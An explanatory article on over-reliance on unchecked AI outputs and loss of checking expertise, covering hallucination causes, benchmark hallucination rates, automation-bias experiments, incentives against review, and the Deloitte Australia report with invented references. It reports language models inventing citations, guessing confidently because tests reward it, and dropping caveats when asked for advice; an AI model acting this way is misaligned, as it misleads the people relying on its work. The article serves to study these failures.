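# Over-reliance on unverified AI outputs in research, law and finance, and the loss of the expertise needed to check them

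## What counts as relying too much on an AI output?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means accepting what an AI system produces more often than its accuracy and the consequences of error justify. Engineers and psychologists first studied the problem in cockpits and control rooms. The problem spread to desk work after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as researchers, lawyers, analysts and accountants began using language models (programs that produce text in answer to a request) to draft, summarise, calculate and cite. Some pass on the results without checking them. Over the years, people who no longer do a kind of work themselves may also lose the ability to tell when it is wrong.

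Suppose a junior lawyer asks a language model for a memo on whether a client can end a supply contract early. Within minutes, the model produces five pages citing nine court cases, each with the parties' names, a court, a year, and a volume and page number. Eight of the cases exist, but the ninth is a hallucination, the usual term for plausible but false content from a model. Its citation looks as real as the others. If the lawyer forwards the memo to a partner, and the partner sends it to the client, all three have relied on a case that no court decided.

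### Why the false case reads like the real ones

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software adds one of the likelier tokens to the text. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing until it predicts the next token well. In a legal citation, for example, a surname and "v." are likely to be followed by another surname and then a volume number. The model generates the citation the same way whether or not the case exists. It doesn't look the case up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool, and even then it generates its description of the search result by the same procedure.

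*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces language models' falsehoods to a problem of classification. If training gives a model no way to separate true statements from false ones of the same form, it will produce some of the false ones. Citations contain many details that a model has little chance to learn. The page on which a minor judgment begins, for example, may appear only once in the training text, and no pattern predicts it, whereas the basic rules of contract law appear thousands of times.

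Kalai and colleagues also argue that the fault persists after further training because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so guessing always gives the higher average score. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8 points.

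Models also sound confident because developers train them towards answers that people rate highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A fluent fabrication can therefore be rated higher than an admission that the model doesn't know.

Whether better engineering could eliminate hallucination is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs, though a model could still almost never err on contract law. The same review cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that the probabilities they assign to answers roughly match how often those answers are right. Models therefore contain some information about their uncertainty,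 but it does not reliably appear in what they write. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models asked to state their confidence mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, whatever their accuracy. Those were older models, but asking "are you sure?" is still a poor test.

### When a tool's record justifies trusting it

Verification means checking an output against something independent of the system that produced it, such as the cited judgment, the underlying data or a proof checker. Asking the same model whether a case it cited is real does not count.

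Nobody verifies everything, or should try to. An accountant who redid every calculator sum by hand would be wasting the client's money. A rough rule is that a check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the time, money and skill the check takes. If 1% of a model's citations are false, a memo citing nine cases has about a 9% chance of containing at least one false case (1 − 0.99⁹). Looking up all nine takes perhaps fifteen minutes. A lawyer can reasonably skip this for a private note on what to read next, but it is well worth doing for a court filing, where one invented case can bring a sanction.

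On this account, overreliance is a bad habit, and a single outcome does not show whether someone has it. A lawyer who never checks filings relies too much on AI even if all nine cases cited in one of them happen to be real. An analyst who gets a rare wrong answer has not relied too much if the question was low-stakes and the tool had a long record of accuracy.

The rule also shows how lost expertise makes matters worse. As the checker's skill declines, d falls and c rises, so skipping the check seems increasingly sensible to them, even though p and L have not changed. Someone who cannot check an output has reason to find someone who can, or to leave the output unused, but no reason to trust it more.

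Knowing p is the hard part, because a system's record on one task is weak evidence about how it will do on another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, call the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because the leading ones answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. People who succeed at hard tasks can usually do easy ones, and a user who assumes the same of a language model will misjudge it. Clark and Chalmers imagined a man named Otto who keeps his memories in a notebook and consults it automatically, so that the notebook works as part of his mind. Margondai and colleagues reply that nobody should endorse a language model's output automatically, and they consider doing so the dominant failure of human-AI teams.

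Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, which means following an automated suggestion instead of seeking information and using one's own judgment. Experiments have found it in skilled people as well as novices, and it leads to two kinds of mistakes. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong suggestion, like the lawyer who cites the ninth case. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

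The opposite fault is underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring good advice. It causes problems too, though the news seldom covers them. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. In a study that Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and had the extra work of checking the computer. A firm that required staff to redo every AI output from scratch would have much the same problem.

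### Which errors are hardest to check

The memo could be wrong in at least four ways, and they call for very different amounts of skill.

The easiest AI error to catch is a citation to a source that does not exist. A careful trainee with no knowledge of contract law can check for one in a minute or two by searching a legal database or a library catalogue. The only real difficulty is that the database may lack an obscure source that does exist.

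Errors are harder to catch when the source is real but does not support the claim. The memo might cite a genuine judgment for a rule that the court mentioned only while summarising the losing side's argument. To catch this, someone has to read the judgment and know which passages bind later courts and which are asides. In science, the equivalent skill is seeing that a paper reports a correlation where the summary claims a cause. Searching for the source will not reveal these errors, and confirming that it exists may even make the reader less careful.

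An AI output can also reach a wrong conclusion from correct inputs through faulty calculation or inference. A memo might count a notice period from the date of the letter when the contract counts from its receipt, or a valuation might apply an interest rate that includes inflation to cash flows that exclude it. Rerunning the arithmetic catches arithmetic errors, but to notice a wrong method, the checker must know the right one well.

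Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. If a later statute changed the rule and the memo does not mention it, there is nothing on the page to look up. The reader has to know already what a complete answer would contain, or do the research independently, which is the work the memo was supposed to save. Omissions do not necessarily disappear as models improve. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one test used to rate coding agents because it more often left key facts out of its answers.

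This order typically holds, though rerunning a short script can be quicker than reading a ninety-page judgment. Invented sources are the easiest kind of error for outsiders to detect, so the public tallies of them in court filings and scientific papers cover the mistakes that take the least expertise to find. Nobody has comparable tallies for the other three kinds, and there is no good reason to think they are rarer.

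### Bainbridge's ironies

More than forty years ago, Bainbridge, writing about process plants and flight decks, argued that automation erodes the skill it depends on. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice, which the automation has removed. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the system run may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades as well, because people retrieve best what they use often. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong,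 and the job then needs more skill than usual.

Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. Bainbridge also described what people now call never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that normally teaches it. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the day, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

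Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it an impossible task for operators to judge whether a computer's decision is wrong when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. The last irony in the paper is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on human training.

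The points about reaction time and vigilance matter less for a memo, because a plant operator may have seconds or minutes, while a lawyer has the afternoon and can look up the judgment in a database. The point about knowledge seems to apply almost fully. A lawyer who used to read thirty cases to cite nine also picked up a sense of the field, and that sense would have revealed the missing statute.

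Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and examples and does not measure how fast skills decay. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology. It found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained. Margondai and colleagues regard the matter as open for generative AI, noting that calculators improved students' problem-solving in classroom studies.

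### Where the models stand in late 2026

Language models are far more capable than they were in 2023. Late that year, researchers published a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that the leading models had passed the experts within roughly a year. But the rate at which models give a wrong answer when they could have given none has not stabilized.

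Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark for this. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, business, health and science, each with a short exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The models work without search or other tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, and state that abstaining is better than being wrong. The "hallucination rate" is then

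wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

This rate is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. People often misread it as the share of all answers that are false, which is usually much smaller. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

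In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put the rate at 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from the published, rounded scores, and the last column excludes partly correct answers.

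| Model and effort setting | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | about 4% |

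Which of these models is safest to rely on depends on whether the user will check the answers. Fable 5.2 gives by far the most right answers and is probably the best choice for someone who will verify each one. Argon is better for someone who will verify nothing, because it seldom gives a false answer, though it leaves about half the questions without a right one. A low rate alone proves little, since a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest on the benchmark, at 8%.

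Models have improved a lot over the past year. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. Fable 5.2 now scores 67, though on a revised set, after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. But the hallucination rate does not fall steadily from one release to the next. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the revised questions, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor. Users therefore have to relearn how far to trust a model with each new version.

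These percentages are not error rates for everyday work. The questions are deliberately hard, and a model with a search tool can look up much of what it would otherwise get wrong. The benchmark also tests recall of single facts, so we can infer little from it about how often models misdescribe sources, make bad inferences or leave things out.

### How many people use AI at work

In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI daily in their jobs, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's running survey, *Artificial Intelligence*. Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises* that the figures a year earlier were 10%, 23% and 45%. Daily use is highest in technology, at 44%, followed by finance at 29% and professional services, which normally includes law and accounting firms, at 24%. In the seven other industries, it ranges from 8% to 17%.

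In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency. They were judging their own work, and people who don't check AI outputs will tend to feel more productive than those who do.

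## Why do skilled people accept wrong answers from AI?

People who overestimate their own productivity may also overestimate how carefully they check AI outputs. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more.

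The survey cannot show whether people skip checks because they trust the tool, or trust it because they only give it jobs that need few checks. A worse problem is that people cannot report errors they never noticed, such as an invented legal case they accepted without question. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, and they often plant the errors themselves.

### Attention and rare errors

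The standard explanation of automation bias is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argue, according to Okumura's summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), that people skip independent checks because their attention is limited, and skip more when their mental load is heavy.

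A junior lawyer with three deadlines can't check everything closely, and a finished memo from a tool that was right last week looks like the safest thing to check less. The lawyer may read every line of the memo without opening any of the judgments it cites. This can happen even if the lawyer doesn't believe the tool is infallible, so knowing that models invent cases is weak protection when time is short. If this explanation is right, we should expect people to rely on a tool more when they are short of time, and skill to give only partial protection, because experts have limited attention too.

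Staying vigilant is harder when errors are rare. If 1% of citations are false, a lawyer who checks every case in a series of nine-case memos will find nothing wrong in about nine memos out of ten. At 0.1%, only one memo in more than a hundred will contain a false case. Checking the other memos takes time and produces no visible result, so the lawyer is much like Bainbridge's operators watching a quiet display. Experiments with language models are little help in estimating how far vigilance falls, because in most of them the AI is wrong on about half the questions or nearly all of them. In ordinary work, errors are far rarer and the checking goes on for years.

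### Anchoring on the machine's estimate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over fifteen years' experience. Each specialist estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

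The specialists relied on the AI more under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The specialists' final estimates behaved like a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Under the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Averaging two independent estimates is sensible when they are about equally good, so these weights do not prove that anyone made a mistake. It is more worrying that the AI's estimate still influenced the specialists, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own.

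One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often the AI moved a specialist's estimate across that threshold. This happened in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assisted estimates, which is within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

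Yet the specialists' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Suppose the true figure is 27%, the specialist first estimates 35%, and the AI gives 11%. The halfway point, 23%, is closer to the truth than the specialist's first estimate but on the wrong side of the cutoff.

These harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but the estimates involved were off by an average of 28 points with it, compared with 19 without it. Some of the reversals might have happened without AI, because specialists sometimes give a different answer when they look at the same tissue two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how many would have.

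### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate reasoning. Shaw and Nave studied this with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems at first to cost ten cents, but it costs five.

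In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot got 46% right. Those with access to it got 71% right on the puzzles where it was correct and 32% where it was not. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, though about half of its answers were wrong.

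In a second experiment, people followed wrong advice 72% of the time with a thirty-second limit on each puzzle and 75% without it, so the limit did not increase deference as the attention account predicts. A possible reason is that typing a question to a chatbot also takes time, whereas the pathologists' AI estimate was already on the screen.

It is debatable whether any of this is irrational. The chatbot was a version of ChatGPT, and many participants presumably knew from experience that it is good at puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be the right choice. They consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias, but their experiments mostly measure errors of commission.

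People also become less willing to say "I don't know" when they have AI, which is harder to defend. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The effect was just as strong when people were shown the AI's answer without asking for it.

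Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain this, because the advice was bad. That goes a bit too far, since the participants did not know it was bad. But they could have declined to answer without penalty, and they had only one unsourced sentence about an obscure detail to go on.

### Fluency as a sign of accuracy

When a person writes a clear and well-organised explanation, it is decent evidence that they understand the subject, because it is hard to write one otherwise. Readers judge language models the same way, even though the models write just as smoothly when they are wrong.

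Readers also look for caveats. A careful human adviser hedges when the evidence is thin, so a lack of hedging suggests that the evidence is solid. Okumura tested whether this signal is reliable in four leading models of early 2026, using six business scenarios about companies adopting AI. Each scenario included a correlation too weak to establish a cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models declined to draw a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. When it asked for practical advice on the same figures, they declined in 7% to 18%.

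When a single follow-up sentence asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, they included the warning in 71% to 100% of cases. So they could produce the warning, but mostly left it out when the user asked for a recommendation. An analyst who asks for a recommendation and takes the lack of caveats as a good sign is misreading it, because whether caveats appear depends mainly on how the question was phrased.

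### The effort of disagreeing

Accepting a suggestion typically takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had prepared the figures and made some of them wrong. One group only had to mark the wrong figures, while the other also had to type in the right ones.

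People who had to type a correction objected less often. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. The paper's abstract leaves out the drop in wrongly rejected figures, which makes the result sound worse than it was. The harm in accepting more suggestions depends on how often they are wrong. In legal citations from a good model, most suggestions are right, but the few wrong ones cause serious harm.

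Participants who began with three wrong figures in a row were no more careful with the remaining seven than those who began with three right ones. Existing attitudes mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a questionnaire on AI a week earlier, and those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

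### What cited sources do to trust

Many AI tools now display sources next to their answers, on the theory that users will check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians in 21 countries used such sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone. Then they saw the model's answer with the passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

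Pooled accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the model, their response depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported its answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
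| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the sources was generally reasonable, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support in them, compared with 66% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because people don't check an answer that looks verifiable.

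The second row of the table rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so a physician who was already half persuaded may have read a vague passage generously without the citation changing their mind. But Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's stated trust, which makes it more likely that citations themselves have some effect.

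The model was Llama-4 Scout, which is well behind the leading models of late 2026. A better model would give physicians fewer wrong answers, but there is no obvious reason they would reject the remaining ones more often.

### A higher average with new errors in it

Overall, the physicians still did better with the model. Their wrong answers fell from 215 to 128 out of 736, and 37 of the 46 improved.

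The physicians would have done better still if they had always accepted the model's answer. The published counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians using it. On these questions, underreliance led to more errors than overreliance. The physicians kept a wrong answer 61 times when the model was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when the model was wrong. They also gave up six right answers that the model agreed with, so its advice does not explain those errors.

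If the physicians had switched to the model's answer whenever it was right and kept their own whenever it was wrong, they would have scored 94%, six and a half points higher than the model alone. With the checking they actually did, they scored about five points lower than the model alone.

Whether the tool helps on balance also depends on who is using it. The physicians corrected 51% of their wrong answers but changed 4.4% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who is right about 92% of the time unaided would gain nothing, and anyone more accurate would get worse. The rates would surely differ for such a person, but experts have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. An average gain across all users can therefore hide a smaller gain, or even a loss, among experts.

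The new errors also fall on different cases from the ones the tool corrects. A patient whom the physician would have diagnosed correctly, and who now gets the wrong treatment, does not benefit from other patients' better diagnoses. This does not justify giving up a tool that prevents nearly five errors for each new one seen with its use, but it is a good reason to count the two kinds separately, which few studies do. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

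### Does expertise protect?

Expertise can mean long experience, skill at the particular task, or an understanding of the tool, and the evidence on whether it protects people from automation bias differs for each.

Long experience seems to help somewhat. Rosbach and colleagues grouped their specialists into four bands, from under five years' experience to over fifteen, and reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up. However, only two of the 28 were in the lowest band. Lower reliance also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since experienced specialists may reject good advice along with the bad. Specialists who felt more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when the AI was present relied on it more.

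Skill at the task itself probably matters more than motivation. In the emissions experiment, the online workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules, and more motivation would not have helped much with those.

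*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine earlier experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used specialists doing tasks that fitted their work. Among the studies that did find it, the bias was much weaker when specialists did such tasks. Many of the other studies paid anonymous online workers to predict things like whether a criminal would reoffend, a subject the workers knew little about and had no stake in. This makes it hard to tell whether the specialists did better because they knew more or because they cared more.

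Skill does not fully protect people, though. Of the 46 physicians, 43 had completed their specialist training, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after it. As a group, they gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed to have a source.

A little knowledge of AI can make people more likely to over-rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to make identifications in a national security setting, with advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course could plausibly move a sceptical novice into the most vulnerable group. Chanda and colleagues mention another study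 in which flawed suggestions from a language model made clinicians less accurate, even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

Users of a tool most need to know how often it is wrong on their kind of question, but they do not seem to learn this just by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of five reasoning questions with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the unreliable model 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, which was not a meaningful difference.

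People in that experiment trusted the model at first and became warier only after seeing it fail. A lawyer may not learn that a cited case is false until the other side looks for it, months after the filing. An analyst who used the wrong interest rate in a valuation may never discover the mistake.

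## Why do organisations let unchecked AI work through?

An employer could make up for its staff's lapses by paying someone to check their work. Whether it does depends largely on money. As for a single user, a check is worthwhile when its cost, c, is less than p × d × L, where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance of catching it and L is the loss if it gets through. But the employer will count only its own losses unless it also cares about other people's.

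Suppose an AI tool drafts a court brief with 30 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Suppose also that checking all 30 costs $600 and catches every false one. Checking is then worth the money if filing a brief with false citations would cost the firm more than about $2,300 ($600 ÷ 0.26), and an angry client could easily cost it more than that.

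### Better tools weaken the case for checking

If the firm buys a better tool, with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a false citation in the brief falls to about 3% and the threshold rises to about $20,300. A firm that would lose $10,000 from a false citation had good financial reason to check every brief from the old tool, but it no longer does, because a $600 check now prevents an average loss of only about $300. The firm saves money by not checking, but the courts are worse off, because about 30 of every 1,000 briefs now reach them with a false citation, where none did before.

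The number of errors can also rise when checking habits stay the same. If the error rate falls tenfold while the number of unchecked citations grows twentyfold, the number of false citations doubles. A rising count of AI errors is therefore poor evidence that the tools are getting worse.

A firm that pays a reviewer to catch errors runs into a similar problem. Suppose the reviewer values the effort of reading a memo carefully at $20, and the firm pays a bonus whenever the final memo is correct. If 1% of memos contain an error, careful reading raises the chance of a bonus by at most one percentage point, so the bonus has to be at least $2,000 per memo. If only 0.1% contain an error, the bonus has to be at least $20,000, and a reviewer who reads nothing will still collect it for 999 out of 1,000 memos.

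*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that, under a simple bonus, the expected payment needed to motivate checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but no scheme that depends only on accuracy can stop it. Random spot checks don't help, because they rarely find an error in work that is almost always right. Planting errors can solve this problem. If one memo in ten contains a planted error, a $200 bonus for catching it covers $20 of effort per memo, however good the AI is. The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so it doesn't cover a lawyer whom a court can fine.

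Yin and colleagues build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of that work, an employer may rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or even prefer a less reliable tool because it keeps reviewers alert. The summary is labelled as partly AI-generated.

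### Other people bear much of the loss

In the example, a false citation cost the firm $10,000. Suppose it also costs the client, the other side and the court a combined $15,000. The total of $25,000 is above the $20,300 threshold, so checking is worthwhile for the group as a whole, but the firm will still skip it because its own loss is only $10,000. A fine of a little over $10,300 would make checking worthwhile for the firm too. If only half of false citations are discovered, the fine would have to be twice as large.

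*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI work because courts have made skipping the checks more expensive than doing them. This is too optimistic about lawyers in general, since judges keep finding invented cases in filings. But the threat of a fine does give lawyers a reason to check, while most readers of a consultant's report or a market analysis have no power to fine anyone.

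Employees' and employers' interests can conflict in the same way. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In its illustrative figures, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker who can't check the AI's work effectively therefore loses 1.4 units on average by using it, and will use it whenever doing the task by hand would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer loses 2.6 units on average when that worker uses the AI. It bears only 30% of the worker's effort, which is at most 1.5 units because the task never takes more than 5, so it would always prefer that worker to do the task by hand.

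The people in this model are neither overconfident nor inattentive, so although automation bias makes matters worse, removing it would not be enough to stop unchecked work getting through. The model also predicts abrupt changes in behaviour, because a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. One employee may delegate everything while another, with almost the same ability to check the work, delegates nothing.

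### Several reviewers can be worse than one

Large organisations rarely rely on a single check. A junior employee drafts, a manager reviews, a partner signs and a client reads. If three reviewers each independently catch 80% of errors, fewer than 1% get through (0.2³). But each reviewer knows about the others and may assume that someone else has looked up the references. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. If it leads each reviewer to catch only 30% of errors, about 34% get through (0.7³), more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss.

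Budgets encourage organisations to let unchecked AI work through because a firm's accounts immediately show the hours that AI saves on drafting but not the errors that reviewers prevent. A manager who wants to report savings will find it much easier to cut drafting time than to ask for more reviewing time.

AI also gives reviewers more to read. A partner who has ten hours a week to review one memo from each of five juniors can spend two hours on each memo. If AI lets each junior write three memos a week, that falls to 40 minutes, and the partner may not notice that the review has changed. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders also worry that bored reviewers will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

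### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 234-page final report was dated July 2025. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*, Rudge realised that the report cited his colleagues' books for conclusions inconsistent with their work. Ten of its references were to a book that does not exist. It also misspelled a Federal Court judge's name and quoted her saying something she never said.

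Rudge contacted the *Australian Financial Review*, and on 22 August 2025 a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references. One gave a false title to a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, which the report cited to support a point about software design.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, staff used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". They gave the tools the full list of sources. Everyone on the team had received training on the importance of checking outputs against source material. Deloitte reviewed the AI's output and corrected some of the errors, but neither the firm nor the department noticed the rest before the department published the report.

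Leaving the references unchecked is hard to explain as a sensible saving. Looking up 200 references at two minutes each takes under seven hours and costs about A$1,000 at A$150 an hour. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, so the check would have been worth making if the chance of a false reference was above roughly 1%. More likely, the team thought the chance was close to zero because formatting is clerical work. But a language model completing a citation may invent missing details.

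Deloitte stated in a letter that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had been told the cause of the errors. In correspondence that the department released, a senior official replied that nobody had told it that generative AI was responsible. The department had agreed to AI for analysing computer code, not for preparing citations, and Deloitte acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte had said in its September letter that the AI output was reviewed in line with company policy, but in an apology the following month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

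The corrected version of Deloitte's report also needed correction. Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed a second review, and the department published a new version on 3 October. It removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Less than two weeks later, *Deloitte AI Scandal* (Karp, 2025) reported new citation errors. Two academics whose work the new version cited also questioned whether that work had much to do with welfare compliance. Replacing an invented source with an irrelevant one only makes the error harder to find. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version in February 2026.

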